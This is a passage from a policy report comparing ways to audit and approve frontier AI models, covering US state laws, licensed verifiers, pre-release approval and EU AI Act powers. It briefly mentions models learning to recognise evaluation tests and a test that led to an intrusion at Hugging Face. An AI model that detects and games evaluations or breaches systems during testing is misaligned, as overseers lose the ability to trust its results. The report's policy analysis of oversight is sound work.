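|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | External auditor or evaluator |
| California, SB 53 | Law since 2025 | No compulsory audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law since 2025 | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Yearly audit against the company's own safety policies |
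| Massachusetts, Mass Wins Act | Before the legislature | Yearly compliance audit, and a catastrophic-risk evaluation about every four months |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Audit of risk practices, including whether those of the largest developers are good enough |

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California implements the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

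The first draft of New York's RAISE Act also required audits, but lawmakers dropped the requirement before the governor signed it (Irwin, 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*). Illinois was therefore the first state to require audits. Its law covers AI models that bring in more than $500 million a year and take massive computing power to train (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

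An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has kept its own promises, which Irwin calls a fairly light requirement. A company with a vague safety policy can easily pass, which gives companies with strict policies a reason to weaken them. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap for the largest developers by having auditors also judge whether their practices were adequate. Irwin thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

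The Massachusetts bill would give auditors advance access to models and the power to question companies. It would also need many auditors. Five developers with one leading model each would need about 15 risk evaluations and five compliance audits a year. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill under which the government would do some of the work until there were enough private auditors.

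### Licensed verifiers in a regulatory market

Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable risk of mass casualties, and license private companies, called verifiers, to work out how to achieve them. Each developer would have to choose a verifier, pay it and follow its rules. Verifiers would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their work and cancel the licences of those that failed.

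A licensed verifier would write many of the rules it applies, whereas a notified body applies requirements written by legislators and standards bodies. The verifier could therefore change a test within weeks of discovering that models had learned to recognise it.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, adapted the idea. The state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and could have revoked their designation. Certification would have been voluntary, but an early version of the bill gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. A developer that lost its certificate would have lost that defence for later harm. The bill stalled in committee that year.

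A legal defence is a powerful reward for getting a certificate, but if a verifier wrongly approved a dangerous model, the defence might make it harder for victims to win compensation. Legislators could avoid this by denying the defence to a developer that had misled its verifier, or by making the verifier liable for careless work.

Competition creates another danger, because developers may prefer the least demanding verifier. Issuers of securities chose and paid the credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Supporters reply that verifiers would lose their licences if their clients caused harm.

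That reply works for frequent harms. If one verifier's clients had twice as many privacy breaches as another's, the government would soon notice. But until the first AI-assisted pandemic, a strict verifier and a careless one would have the same record on that risk. The government could identify the careless one only by examining its methods, which would require the expert staff that the design was meant to let it do without.

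### Approval before release

This design would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to convince a public authority that a model was safe enough before selling it. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence for its safety was inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Kelsey did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous, whereas the AI Office needs a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk.

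The authority would see everything the developer submitted and could ask for more tests. If it found a problem, the model would stay off the market until the developer had dealt with it. Courts would review refusals, and an independent scientific committee could publish its advice on each application. Applicants could pay much of the cost, as they do at the FDA, where the fee for a new drug application with clinical data exceeds $4 million.

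Delay is the obvious drawback. The European Medicines Agency allows up to 210 days for a standard assessment, not counting the time applicants take to answer its questions. At the rate METR measured in November, models' time horizon would grow nearly fourfold in that period. A slow authority could keep hospitals and companies from using better tools, including software that finds security holes before criminals do. Officials also have a personal reason to be slow, because the public blames them more readily for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one.

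A narrower rule would avoid much of the delay. Only models that reached a new level of dangerous capability would need approval, so updates within a level already assessed could go ahead without it. The authority would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 working days, to decide or ask for more evidence. This would work only if the authority had testers ready when the application arrived and could detect when a developer understated its model's abilities.

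China shows that a government can run a system of this kind at scale. Providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. More than 300 services had done so by the end of 2024. But the assessment mostly covers political content and other illegal or harmful answers, so it is little evidence of whether officials could judge a model's ability to help with weapons.

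To cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, the law would also have to require approval for certain kinds of training, testing or internal use. Officials would then supervise work inside laboratories that are mostly outside the EU.

### How the designs compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence about existing institutions, since nobody has yet tried most of these designs on frontier models.

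| Design | Competence | Independence | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified bodies | Good on procedures, poor on catastrophic risk without outside specialists | Weak, because the developer chooses and pays | Slow at first, since bodies need designation | Moderate, paid by developers |
| Public evaluator | Potentially high, if it can hire | No commercial tie, but exposed to politics | Fast once it has staff, which may take years | High, paid by taxpayers or a levy |
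| Accredited private auditors | High in a few organisations | Depends on who pays and who controls publication | Weeks to months for each audit | About $300,000 to over $1 million for each AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit |
| Licensed verifiers | Unproven | Weak, unless the government checks them closely | Potentially fast | Developers' fees, plus public supervision |
| Approval before release | Depends on the authority's testers | No commercial tie, but exposed to politics | Slowest | High, including the cost of delay |

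Every design needs people who understand both the models and the hazards. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Five new institutions competing for the same specialists would probably do worse than one or two that employed them well.

This favours the division of labour that Stein and colleagues suggest. Public testers would concentrate on the most dangerous capabilities, where secrecy is essential and a developer's money could do most harm. Private auditors, paid from a common fund, would examine procedures and information security, which many more people have the skills to assess. Governments could require approval before release for the most capable models once the public testers had shown that they could assess one in weeks. If a government required approval before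 then, officials would either copy the developer's conclusions or hold up models they did not understand.

### What the AI Act already permits

The Commission could begin much of this without a new law. It can enlarge the AI Office as far as the budget allows, evaluate models under Article 92 and appoint outside experts to test them. Article 84 also provides for EU testing support structures for AI, which could give the office access to permanent laboratories.

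Developers can hire AVERI-style auditors at any time. The AI Office could encourage signatories to revise the Code of Practice to make regular audits of the whole company a standard commitment instead of an option. The revised code would not bind companies that refused to sign, but the office could ask them what they had done instead.

The Commission can add designation codes to Annex XIV by delegated act, but a code for biological risk would not give notified bodies any authority over frontier models. The EU would need new legislation to require certificates for models, audits by accredited firms or approval before release, to impose a levy on developers, or to create a separate agency.

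Licensed verifiers would also need new legislation, and they might face the highest legal barrier. The Meroni judgment on delegated discretion concerned bodies set up under private law, and a company that wrote its own safety rules for frontier models would have wide discretion.

The AI Office could also use the American audits. If auditors report to the boards of Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI in 2027, the office could use Article 91 to request the full reports, including any unpublished criticism.
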